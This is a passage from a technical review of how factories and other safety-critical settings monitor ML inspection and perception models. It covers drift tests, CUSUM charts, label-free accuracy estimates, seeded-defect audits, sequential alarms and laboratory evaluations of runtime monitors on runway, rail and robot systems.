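Indicators that stay within their limits are weaker evidence than they seem. Ratiu and colleagues stress that a claim can be false while its indicator shows nothing. Seeded tests, for example, cover only the kinds of crack that someone thought to seed. *CUBICS* (2026) also points out that most runtime monitors report only whether a limit has been violated, not the probability of failure. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes using such reports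 to update confidence in a claim, which grows slowly while there are no violations and drops immediately after one. The method has run only in a simulation of a system that detects construction cones, and its users still have to choose how fast confidence should grow.

Engineers can also list in advance the possible defeaters of a claim, meaning whatever would defeat it. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording, for each defeater, the event that would trigger it, how the plant would detect it, the response and the remaining risk. For defeaters that nobody listed, Ratiu and colleagues suggest adding indicators that check whether the existing indicators are adequate. For example, if a customer returns a cracked brake part from a week in which every measurement stayed within its limits, the plant has to revise its set of indicators as well as repair the station.

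## Detecting a loss of accuracy when correct answers are missing

Seeded tests and customer complaints give a plant a few correct answers, but on an ordinary day the inspection station records almost nothing except photographs and scores. Naveed and colleagues note that deployers therefore use changes in the inputs and predictions as a substitute for measuring performance. Better statistics cannot remove every limit of this substitute.

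### Why inputs and outputs are not enough

Suppose the model normally passes 100 parts a day that have a faint mark. Ten of them are cracked, and these are the only defects the station misses. One week the number of marked parts rises to 200 a day. If the extra marks are oil smears, the model still passes ten cracked parts a day. If they are the usual mixture of one crack to nine harmless marks, it passes 20. If they are all fine cracks from a worn tool, it passes 110. As long as the marks look alike in the images, the scores are also the same in all three cases, so no calculation that uses only images and scores can tell the cases apart.

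Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that complete knowledge of the old data, including the correct answers, and of the new inputs is not generally enough to determine a model's accuracy on the new data. That also requires an assumption about the change strong enough to fix P(Y | X), the probability of each answer given the input, for the new data. No single method therefore works for every kind of change. In their example, the new inputs fit input drift and a change in the mix of outcomes equally well. These two explanations imply different error rates, so a method that correctly estimates accuracy under one gives the wrong estimate under the other.

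Importance weighting shows how an assumption fills the gap. It takes old inputs with known answers and gives more weight to those that have become more common:

estimated error = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × eᵢ, with w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

Here n is the number of old labelled inputs, eᵢ is 1 if the model got input xᵢ wrong and 0 otherwise, and p_old and p_new describe how often such an input occurred then and occurs now. Suppose 5% of the parts at commissioning were black, and the model missed 60% of the defects on black parts and 5% of the defects on other parts. If black parts now make up 20% of production and are defective as often as the others, the estimated miss rate is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5% = 16%. The plant can calculate this without new labels. But the estimate is right only if P(Y | X) has stayed the same, which *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes as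 the common assumption of such methods. The method also fails for a red variant that never appeared in the old data, because there are no old examples of it to reweight.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

A two-sample test makes a more modest claim. It compares a reference sample with a recent one and estimates whether chance alone could explain the difference. For a single measurement such as brightness, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test:

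D = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

F_old(z) is the share of reference images with brightness z or less, and F_new(z) is the same share for recent images. The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses D, the largest absolute difference between F_old(z) and F_new(z) at any z. With n reference and m recent images, the test raises an alarm at the 5% level if D exceeds about 1.36 × √((n + m)/(n × m)). For 500 images in each sample, this limit is 0.086. If 50% of the reference images and 60% of the recent images are at or below some brightness, D is at least 0.10 and the test raises an alarm.

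For many measurements at once, engineers often use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a function k(a, b) that is large when two inputs are similar:

MMD² = mean k(old, old′) + mean k(new, new′) − 2 × mean k(old, new)

If both samples come from the same source, inputs are as similar across the samples as within them, so the result is close to zero. *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (2026) uses this statistic for a model that predicts quality in sintering, a process that uses heat to fuse powdered material.

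Such a test can raise an alarm when accuracy hasn't fallen, because it measures whether the inputs changed and large samples make it very sensitive. With 20,000 images on each side, the KS limit falls to 0.014. A shift from 50% to 51.5% of images below some brightness would set it off, though it might not change any of the model's decisions. Engineers could find a more useful limit by dimming the lamp in steps and recording when the model begins to miss more defects. The test can also miss a real loss of accuracy, which is more dangerous. A hairline crack covers few pixels, so a film of dust can hide it while barely changing the brightness.

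The usual limits also assume that the readings are independent. Jourdan (2024), in *Addressing Concept Drift in Machine Learning-Based Monitoring of Manufacturing Processes*, found this assumption invalid in the manufacturing uses studied. Parts from one batch of steel resemble one another, so 500 photographs from two batches provide little information about how much batches normally differ. The test then flags an ordinary new batch as drift. To correct this, Jourdan preprocesses the reference data so that the test compares recent data with a suitable local reference.

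### Adding up small changes

Lamps age slowly, and a test on one day's data may never find enough change to raise an alarm. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small deviations until they become conclusive. Let zᵢ be the amount by which the i-th contrast reading from the printed test pattern is below its commissioning average, in standard deviations. Then

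Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + zᵢ − k), with C₀ = 0 and an alarm when Cᵢ > h

The allowance k cancels ordinary variation, and h is the alarm threshold. With k = 0.5, the readings 0.2, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.6 give sums of 0, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.4. No single reading is remarkable, but the sum is already about halfway to a threshold of h = 5.

The lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026) recommend setting k to half the shift that the chart is meant to detect. For a shift of that size, this gives the shortest average delay of any chart with the same average time between false alarms. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a stable lamp causes a false alarm about once in 930 readings, and a drop of one standard deviation triggers an alarm after about ten. At one reading per eight-hour shift, that means one false alarm in ten months and a delay of three to four days. An alarm triggered only by a single reading three standard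 deviations too low would take 44 readings on average to detect the same drop.

CUSUM is an established industrial method, and ISO's *Control charts* (2021) covers it for measurements and counts. Its use on AI components is newer. *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a model that looks for breast cancer. When the monitored performance measure shifted by 1.5 standard deviations, the chart detected the change in five days on average, with about 293 days between false alarms. The paper adds that the chart also works on quantities that need no labels. The chart then detects a change in that quantity, and the plant still has to establish whether the accuracy has changed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) provides a free tool for setting up such charts. According to the FDA's *AIM-CU documentation*, the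 tool derives the settings from an acceptable rate of false alarms and estimates the detection delay for a given shift.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Other methods try to estimate accuracy itself. The simplest takes the average of cᵢ, the probability that the model gives its own chosen answer:

estimated accuracy = (1/n) × Σ cᵢ

A model's average confidence can serve as an estimate of its accuracy if a confidence of 90% still means that the model is right nine times out of ten. A variant described in *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) starts from the known accuracy on old data and uses the change in average confidence as an estimate of the loss in accuracy.

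Garg and colleagues' method, Average Thresholded Confidence, requires only that the model's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. It sets a threshold t on old labelled data so that the share of inputs with confidence below t equals the model's error rate. The estimated error on new data is the share of new inputs below t. For example, if the model got 20 of 1,000 old images wrong, t is set so that exactly 20 of the 1,000 have confidence below it. If 50 of 1,000 new images fall below t, the estimated error is 5%. In tests on image and text benchmarks, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

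Monitoring the station requires a more precise estimate than that. With 1% defects, a 5% miss rate and 1% of sound parts wrongly rejected, the model misses 10 defects and rejects 198 sound parts a day, for a total of 208 errors, or 1.04%. If the miss rate rises to 20%, it misses 40 defects and the total rises to 238 errors, or 1.19%. An estimate of overall accuracy would have to be accurate to within about a tenth of a percentage point to reveal this fourfold rise in missed defects.

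Estimating the miss rate separately is harder. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports errors for estimates of sensitivity, the share of true cases a model finds, and precision, the share of its detections that are correct. In one set of results on small everyday images with synthetic shifts, estimates based on average confidence were off by about 40 percentage points. The best methods, which treat each class separately, were still off by 8.5 points, more than the difference between a 5% and a 10% miss rate.

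*Handling data drift in deep learning-based quality monitoring* (2025) tested models that inspect images of friction stir welds, which join metal by rubbing it until it softens. Models with better-calibrated confidence were better at predicting their own failures under drift, and some network designs gave more useful confidence values than others. A plant that intends to monitor confidence should therefore compare how well each candidate model's confidence predicts its failures, as well as its accuracy, before choosing one.

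A second model can also learn to predict where the first one fails. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) count the inputs that such an estimator flags as likely errors and raise an alarm when the share rises. They aim to react only to changes that harm performance. On four public data sets, the estimators explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors, yet they flagged between 40% and 90% of the high-error cases. Usually no more than a quarter of the flags were wrong, though in some tests 40% were. The guarantee against false alarms assumes that the share of inputs wrongly flagged does not rise in service, which the plant cannot check without labels.

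| Method | Assumption it adds | A case where it fails at the station |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test or CUSUM on inputs | A harmful change alters the measured quantity | The customer stops accepting small scratches |
| Importance weighting by inputs | P(Y \| X) is unchanged, and every new kind of input occurred before | A new coating makes harmless marks look like cracks |
| Weighting by outcomes | Defective and sound parts look as before, and only their shares change | The lamp ages |
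| Matching old inputs to new ones | Each input may look different but keeps its correct answer | A worn punch doubles the number of cracks |
| Average confidence | Confidence still matches the chance of being right | Dust hides cracks, and the model confidently passes the parts |
| Thresholded confidence | The share of low-confidence inputs still equals the error rate | A glossy finish lowers confidence, but the answers stay correct |
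| Learned error estimator | Wrong flags do not become more common | The estimator flags a harmless new part variant |

Researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the outcomes and a few input features to change together, and *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* handles a changed population and faulty data at the same time. Garg and colleagues' proof also applies to these methods, so a plant that relies on any of these estimates still has to check them against some correct answers.

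### Auditing passed parts and seeding defects

The direct way to get correct answers is to audit parts that the model passed. Suppose inspectors carefully re-examine 200 of these parts a day, chosen at random. The model passes about 19,600 parts a day, and at a 5% miss rate ten of them are defective, so the inspectors would find about 0.1 defects a day (200 × 10/19,600). At a 10% miss rate, they would find about 0.2.

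With counts this small, it takes a long time to tell the two rates apart. Over 90 days, the audit would find an average of 9 defects at the lower rate and 18 at the higher. If the plant raises an alarm at 15 or more, it would have about a 4% chance of a false alarm at the lower rate and about an 80% chance of detecting the higher rate. By then, inspectors would have examined 18,000 parts, and about 900 extra defective parts would have left the factory. The same audit would detect a larger failure sooner, needing about 17 days at a miss rate of 20%.

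Seeding is much faster because every seeded part is defective, while only one in 2,000 passed parts is. With 170 seeded defects, the model misses 8.5 on average if its miss rate is 5%, and 17 if it is 10%. If the plant raises an alarm at 14 or more misses, it has a 4.7% chance of a false alarm and an 81% chance of detecting the higher rate. The audit needs about a hundred times as many parts to reach the same certainty.

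Defects seeded to test a model may differ from real ones. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (2026) notes that examples of defects are costly to collect, and its design relies less on a representative set. Suppose 30% of real defects are hairline cracks and the rest are dents, and the model misses 12% of the cracks and 2% of the dents. The true miss rate is 0.3 × 12% + 0.7 × 2% = 5%. If hairline cracks make up only 10% of the seeded defects, the seeded test gives 3%. If the model then starts to miss 45% of hairline cracks, the true rate rises to 14.9%, but the test gives only 6.3%. The plant can reweight the results if it knows the real mix of defects, but not for a type it has never seeded.

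Seeded parts pick up new scratches as staff reuse them, which can make them easier to detect. A stored picture of a defect is a poor substitute for a real part because it bypasses the camera lens and so can't reveal that the lens is dusty. Staff also have to mark and recover every seeded part, because at a 5% miss rate the model passes eight or nine of the 170 as good. Seeded cases can also test the operator, but that needs a separate design.

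A plant should therefore keep a small random audit alongside the seeding, and can make it more efficient by sampling more heavily from passed parts with high defect scores. Suppose eight of the ten daily escapes are among the 400 passed parts with the highest scores. If inspectors take 100 parts from that group and 100 from the other 19,200, they find about two defects a day, instead of the 0.1 they would find in 200 parts drawn at random from all passed parts. To estimate the total, they count each defect from the first group as 4 and each from the second as 192, because they examined one part in 4 and one in 192. If the escapes in the first group doubled, they would know within about five days. They would still be slow to detect new misses with low scores, such as cracks that the dust hides completely, so they still need the random sample from the larger group. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware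 Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* describes a method that applies a similar idea over time, requesting labels when its estimate of accuracy becomes too uncertain.

### When many tests run every day

Testing 40 measurements daily, each at the 5% level, produces on average two false alarms a day. If the measurements are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of tests. At 0.05/40 = 0.00125 per test, the chance of any false alarm on a given day is at most 5%, but that can still add up to about a dozen false alarms over 250 working days. The stricter limit also makes real changes harder to detect.

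*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on public census data with 14 features and no drift. One popular measure, the population stability index (PSI), sorts values into bins and adds up (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ/pᵢ), where pᵢ and qᵢ are the old and new shares in bin i. With the customary threshold of 0.2 and 50 records a day, the PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days, because with ten bins and so few records, chance alone produces an index of about 9/50 = 0.18. With 200 records a day it raised an alarm on 1.6 days, and with 300 on none. The paper's evidence on the Bonferroni correction is weaker, because the text describes a substantial reduction in false alarms but the detailed counts are identical with and without the correction.

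Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that a test designed for one fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if repeated forever, even when the model is stable. Correcting for the number of sensors does not solve this problem. Sequential methods limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period.

One such method works like a series of fair bets and can be applied to seeded defects. The plant starts with a score of 1. It multiplies the score by 0.10/0.05 = 2 each time the model misses a seeded defect, and by 0.90/0.95 = 0.947 each time the model catches one. If the true miss rate is 5%, the average factor is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. By a standard theorem, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, however long the plant continues and however often staff check it. At a miss rate of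 10%, the score reaches 20 after about 160 seeded defects on average, and at 20% after about 35. To monitor 40 such scores together, the plant can raise the threshold from 20 to 800.

This guarantee makes the method slower to detect a late change. During a long good period the score shrinks, typically to about 1/28 after 200 seeded defects, and it has to recover before it can trigger an alarm. If the plant resets the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, the method becomes a form of CUSUM and reacts faster to a late change. However, false alarms will then occur from time to time, and the plant can only choose how rare they are.

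Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many unlabelled inputs. A second model, or the monitored model itself, supplies provisional labels for the unlabelled inputs. In its basic form, the estimate is

estimated error = (average error against provisional labels, all unlabelled inputs) + (average true error − average error against provisional labels, labelled inputs)

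If the provisional labels give an error of 4% on the unlabelled inputs, but understate the error on the labelled sample by 2 percentage points (5% instead of the true 7%), the estimate is 4% + 2% = 6%. Adding this difference corrects any bias in the provisional labels, so the method needs no assumption about their quality. In a test on progressively noisier images, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step, the true error passed the limit at step 600. The method raised an alarm at about step 760, only slightly earlier than a monitor using the labels alone, which did so at about step 800. A monitor with no labels raised no alarm during the test. The test allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run, and a plant that allowed only 5% would wait longer for an alarm.

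This method tracks the average error since monitoring began. After 300 days at a 5% miss rate, a sudden rise to 20% would take 46 days to raise that average to 7%, so a plant should restart the average regularly. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) presents a method that tracks the current error instead and also limits false alarms, but notes that any assurance about what comes next is limited because shifts are unpredictable.

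### Tests on industrial data

Scoring a drift detector on factory records is difficult because nobody knows exactly when the drift began. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) inserts artificial drifts into seven real data streams so that the true times are known. Researchers often use the model's accuracy after retraining as a substitute for the missing drift times, but *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) argues against this and recommends comparing the alarms directly with the drift times.

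*End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (Bayram, Ahmed and Hallin, 2025) describes work with the Swedish steelmaker Uddeholm. Before remelting steel, the plant pumps air out of a chamber in cycles of up to 20 minutes, and sensors record the pressure ten times a second. From the first two minutes of readings, a model predicts the lowest pressure the pump will reach, so that staff can stop a bad cycle early. A detector compares recent readings with reference data and triggers retraining when they differ by an unusual amount. With the best settings, the model explained about 94% of the variation in the final pressure, compared with about 92% for a version that retrained at fixed intervals. The full system performed 12% better than a model that never changed.

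These results show that updating helped, but they are weaker evidence that the detector worked. More frequent updates gave better predictions whether a detector or a fixed schedule triggered them, so even false alarms could have improved the results. The true lowest pressure is also available within 20 minutes, at the end of each completed cycle, so the plant could measure the model's error directly, which is not possible at the inspection station.

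Detectors on the inputs suited two of Jourdan's three cases. In two milling experiments, one with changed operating conditions and one with machine parts that had aged between runs, they reliably detected the drift. In the third case, a company's pigment production line, the data varied so much from batch to batch that Jourdan instead used a passive scheme with automatic retraining, which effectively monitored a critical component of the sieving machine.

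In *Adaptive Unknown Fault Detection and Few-Shot Continual Learning for Condition Monitoring*, Eslaminia, Lu and colleagues (2026) used four sensors to record ultrasonic metal welding, a process used to make battery packs. They withheld some fault types from training and flagged a weld as unknown if the network's internal representation of it was more than three standard deviations from every known type. The method identified all the unknown samples and had an overall accuracy of 96%, so its mistakes were false alarms on known conditions. The test covered distinct faults on one machine, and gradual wear would probably be harder to separate.

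### What should follow an alarm

If defective parts could be leaving the factory, the plant should restrict the model before investigating, for example by sending the affected part type to manual inspection. It must also decide which earlier parts to recall. Farran warns against confusing the time of an alarm with the time of the change. On a CUSUM chart, the last reading at which the sum was zero gives a rough estimate of when the change began, and the plant can re-examine everything made since then.

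The next task is to find the cause. The FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring*, a research programme for medical devices, treats input changes, output performance and the causes of performance changes as separate problems. At the station, a technician can photograph the same reference parts that the plant used at commissioning. If the images have changed, the fault is in the lamp, lens or camera. If the images look the same, the new parts or the customer's requirements have probably changed. Retraining is the wrong remedy for a dirty lens because it would adapt the model to the dirt, and the next cleaning would cause another shift.

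Correct answers then show whether the change is harmful. Twenty-eight seeded defects are enough to tell a 20% miss rate from the normal 5%. If four or more misses trigger an alarm, the chance of a false alarm is just under 5% and the chance of detecting the higher rate is 84%. If the model passes this test, and a sample of real parts from the suspect period shows no sign of a new defect type, the plant can return to normal inspection and adjust the monitor. If inputs have changed in a way the seeded parts do not represent, inspectors need to label new parts.

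Labelling is often the slowest step. Eslaminia and colleagues group similar unknown samples so that an engineer can label a whole group after examining a few of its members. With five labelled samples of a new fault type, their updated model reached 98% accuracy. They retrained only the last layers of the network, to preserve what it had learned about older faults. How much the sintering system adjusts its model depends on whether the drift is mild, moderate or severe. In arc welding, *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025) uses a detector to start retraining only when the inputs have changed, which also reduces the number of labels needed.

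Automatic retraining is risky when labels are missing, because the model's own mistakes can become its training labels. Abbassi and colleagues warn that even with correct labels, retraining on drifted data does not guarantee a usable model.

The retrained model therefore needs a fresh check on parts that were not used in its training, including parts with the older defect types. The plant now needs evidence that the model is good enough, whereas in normal operation it looks for evidence that the model has got worse. With 170 seeded defects, the plant could return the model to service if the model misses ten or fewer. A model with a 10% miss rate would pass this check only 4% of the time, and one with a 5% miss rate would pass 77% of the time. Eleven to 13 misses would not raise an alarm in normal operation, but they are too many to justify a return to service.

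Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest recalibrating the monitors at set intervals as part of regular maintenance. A retrained model usually needs new reference data, but the plant should still keep the original reference from commissioning. If each retraining replaces it, a slow decline can continue for years in steps too small to raise an alarm.

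## Laboratory tests of automatic monitors

Unlike a population monitor, a per-input monitor assesses each photograph on its own, without the correct answer. In a laboratory, researchers know the correct answer for every test image, so they can count how many errors a monitor catches and how many correct answers it rejects. In tests so far, monitors have caught errors, but some reject about three correct answers for every wrong one, and in one rail test an extra check made the system less safe.

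### Three kinds of per-input monitor

A conditions monitor, which Dario and colleagues call an ODD monitor, checks measured conditions against the operational design domain. Its rules are simple enough for engineers to verify, and it can reject an input before the model runs. It detects a failed lamp or an unapproved part type, but not an error the model makes within the limits or a harmful condition for which nobody set a limit. Limits that are too tight also exclude good inputs, so Christensen and colleagues set the threshold of the domain they built from data using a documented budget for wrongly excluded conditions.

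A familiarity monitor, or out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor, learns from the training data what normal images look like. It can therefore detect an oil film that nobody thought to list, but not a crack that the model misses in an ordinary-looking photograph. Dario and colleagues reserve this category for monitors that use only the input. An anomaly inside the model could come from either a strange image or the model's misreading of a normal one.

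A model monitor, which Dario and colleagues call an out-of-model-scope monitor, uses signals that the model produces, such as a low confidence score, disagreement between several models, an internal pattern unlike those behind correct answers, or a detected object that flickers in and out of successive frames. Such a monitor can catch errors on ordinary images. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a case that the other checks would miss: the image looks valid and the output is confident, but the internal features that normally support the prediction are absent. A model monitor fails when an error produces the same signals as a correct answer, for instance when a faint crack produces the same internal pattern as a sound surface.

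None of the three can detect concept drift, such as a customer's tightened contract.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Much of the research on monitors has tested whether they can recognise unfamiliar inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argued that this is the wrong test, because a monitor should reject wrong answers. They defined a model's scope as the set of inputs that it gets right:

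scope of f = { x : f(x) = correct answer for x }

Because this scope differs from the set of familiar inputs, a familiarity monitor wastes some good answers and lets some errors through.

It is also unclear how different an input must be to count as "unfamiliar". When the researchers brightened a set of small everyday pictures in steps, the model's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. If a monitor treated every picture at the 80% step as unfamiliar, it would discard four correct answers for each error it caught.

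To find out how much this matters, the researchers simulated a perfect familiarity monitor. They mixed ordinary test images with unfamiliar ones and used their knowledge of which were which to reject only the unfamiliar ones. They tested 54 scenarios, pairing each of 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two network designs. When the unfamiliar images showed objects outside the model's categories, every rejection was justified, because the model could not have been right. Even then, the monitor typically missed more than 7% of the model's errors, all of them on ordinary images. When the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated, it missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many correct answers.

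The researchers then compared six real monitors and found that they ranked differently at recognising unfamiliar inputs than at catching errors. A supplier's score for detecting unfamiliar images is therefore poor evidence that a product will catch a model's mistakes. These experiments used pictures of everyday objects and house numbers, but the same reasoning applies whatever the images show.

### A test on runway images

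Dario and colleagues tested all three kinds of monitor together on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They used only synthetic images, made with Google Earth Studio, from the public data set LARD. The stated operating conditions require the aircraft to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and within 4 degrees to either side, with further limits on roll, pitch and yaw. Of the 12,212 training images, 7,868 (64%) met these limits, and they discarded the rest. They trained the model, a small network called YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 images of 22 runways and validated it on 1,458 images of five others. The main test used 2,212 images of 79 further runways, including some outside the limits.

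The model draws a box around the runway. The researchers counted a box as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the total area the two boxes covered, a strict criterion. They counted the whole image as an error if the model missed the runway or drew a wrong box.

The monitors worked in series, and an image had to pass all three:

- The conditions monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude, which in flight would come from satellite navigation and motion sensors.
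- The familiarity monitor measured brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, which describes how varied the pixel values are. It rejected an image if any of the four was extreme compared with the training images.
- The model monitor read the values in the network's last layer before the output. The researchers had recorded the ranges of these values for groups of correct detections, and the monitor rejected detections that fell outside them.

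To score the monitors, Dario and colleagues used three measures from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. For single images, they reduce to simple shares:

safety gain = images the model got wrong and the monitor rejected / all images

residual hazard = images the model got wrong and the monitor accepted / all images

availability cost = images the model got right and the monitor rejected / all images

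Without a monitor, the model's error rate was 20.2%, which equals the safety gain plus the residual hazard. With all three monitors, the safety gain was 9.7%, the residual hazard 10.5% and the availability cost 31.1%. Of the 2,212 images, the model got about 447 wrong. The monitors caught about 215 of these errors and missed about 232. They also rejected about 688 images that the model had got right.

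### What the rejections achieved

The monitors reduced errors from 20.2% to 10.5% of all images, but much of the reduction comes from using the model less. They rejected 40.8% of the images and accepted 59.2%. Among the accepted images, the error rate was 0.105/0.592 = 17.7%, only slightly below the original 20.2%. Of the rejections, 0.311/0.408 = 76% were false. The last two columns of the table give the same calculations for every combination.

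| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | False share of rejections | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| Conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 78% | 19.6% |
| Familiarity | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 79% | 19.9% |
| Model | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 62% | 18.1% |
| Conditions + familiarity | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 79% | 19.5% |
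| Conditions + model | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 73% | 17.6% |
| Familiarity + model | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 74% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 76% | 17.7% |

Rejecting 40.8% of the images at random would have removed 40.8% of the errors, for a safety gain of 8.2%. The three monitors together achieved 9.7%. The model monitor contributed most of the difference. Used alone, it rejected 10.6% of the images and achieved a safety gain of 4.0%, nearly twice the 2.1% expected from random rejection. The familiarity monitor's gain of 4.1% was barely above the 3.9% expected from chance. Adding it to the other two raised the share of rejected images from 27.7% to 40.8% without lowering the error rate among accepted images.

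Dario and colleagues correctly conclude that the monitors complement one another, because the gain from a combination is nearly the sum of the separate gains. However, monitors that rejected images at random would also show nearly additive gains if they rejected different images. Complementary monitors are worth combining only if each one is good at finding errors.

The loss of availability makes the conditions monitor look somewhat worse than it is. An image outside the stated limits should not reach the model, even if the model would have handled it correctly, because the safety evidence does not cover it. About a fifth of the test images were outside the limits, and an aircraft on a normal approach would probably produce a smaller share. Still, the model was wrong on 22% of the images outside the limits and 20% of those inside, so being outside the limits made little difference to its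 accuracy.

### How to reach zero residual hazard

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues corrupted the test images with excess brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three levels of severity. Because the position data stayed the same, the conditions monitor could not react, so they tested only the other two monitors.

The residual hazard alone overstates how well the familiarity monitor performed. The monitor cut it to zero in six of the 15 tests, but in the mildest noise test it did so by rejecting 99.8% of the images, although the model was right on 68% of them. In the test with the strongest brightness, it rejected every image, which guarantees a residual hazard of zero.

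Dario and colleagues consider such high rejection rates acceptable because these corruptions are rare in practice. This is reasonable for thick fog or a failing sensor, when few people would want the model to continue, but less convincing for mild noise, which left most of the answers correct.

The familiarity monitor also missed a harmful corruption. With medium-severity frosted blur, which resembles a view through frosted glass, the model was wrong on 38.6% of the images. The monitor rejected 19.4% of the images, but the error rate among those it accepted was 40.6%, so it did worse than random rejection would have. The blur had presumably changed the four measured properties too little for the monitor to detect.

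The model monitor was weakest when the model failed most often. Under the strongest noise, the model was wrong on 81.6% of the images, and the monitor caught errors on only 4.7%. One likely reason is that this monitor examines the boxes the model draws, so it has nothing to examine when the model finds no runway.

### Trains, robots and process plants

A rail experiment shows that a false rejection can be dangerous as well as costly. In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) simulated a train in a shunting yard whose vision model had to detect signals. They ran 500 simulations for each combination of two safeguards. The first compared the model's detections with a map of the signals. It stopped the train if the model missed a signal on the map, and ignored detections where the map showed none. The second used classical image processing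 to confirm each detected signal.

Without the map or the checker, every run was safe because the train stopped almost immediately at a stop signal that did not exist. With the map alone, the train travelled nearly 40 times as far and 82.8% of runs were safe. Adding the checker removed all false detections, but it also cut correct detections from 9,155 to 2,094, and the share of safe runs fell to 63.0%. The researchers traced this drop to signals that first allowed the train to proceed and then changed to stop. If the checker rejected the new detection, the map no longer protected the train, and it could run past the signal. When they exempted stop signals from the checker, 80.4% of runs were safe. The images came from real video, but the simulation picked them at random at each step, so the percentages are weak evidence about real journeys.

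Robot monitors have produced better results, at least in simulation. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses the internal signals of a model controlling a robot arm. For one such model, the monitor caught 99% of failed attempts and raised false alarms in 3% of successful ones. The researchers had moved objects so that 30% of attempts would fail, and at that rate about 93% of the alarms were genuine. If only 1% of attempts failed, as a factory might require, the monitor would raise about three false alarms for each genuine one.

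The best version caught 8 of 11 failures, with one false alarm, on a physical robot that placed a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot. It typically caught them two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. Two simpler versions did not clearly outperform guessing. *RAFAIL* (2026), which monitors the relationships between objects in the scene, reports a balanced accuracy of 73.4% on three real tasks, compared with 65.2% for the best alternative. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of failures and successes that a monitor correctly identifies, so guessing would score 50%.

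The rule for combining monitors also matters. The runway system rejected an image if any one monitor flagged it. The system in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm only if the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its planned actions are unusually uncertain. This rule still predicted 91% of failures and caused far fewer false alarms than a rule that required only one of the two signs. The looser rule reacted faster and caught more failures, so the paper recommends it where a failure could injure someone or damage expensive equipment.

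Results from a simulator may not carry over to a plant. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compared 11 detectors that look for disturbances in process data, a task related to monitoring an AI component. Blakely took records from a simulated chemical process and from a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium, and added artificial disturbances designed to resemble cyberattacks. All detectors had to keep false alarms to 0.1%. On the simulator, classical statistical methods caught every instance of six of the seven disturbances at the second of four severity levels. On the real facility, detection rates fell unevenly, and neural networks did worst. Detectors that ranked high on one process tended to rank high on the other, so a simulator may help operators choose a detector even though it cannot predict how often the detector will work.

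Factory inspection still lacks a comparable test of a full set of monitors. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* proposes a print check, an anomaly detector and a classifier in series, with a person reviewing uncertain units, but it evaluates only the preparation of the classifier.

### What laboratory tests leave out

Most tests score images one at a time, while real systems act on sequences. An aircraft can probably manage without a single image, since it can estimate its position from the previous one, but not without a view of the runway for long. The published percentages don't show whether rejections are independent or clustered. If the runway monitors rejected 40.8% of images independently, the chance of ten rejections in a row would be about one in 7,800. If the rejections had a lasting cause, such as unusual ground around one airport, the monitors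 could reject the images throughout an approach.

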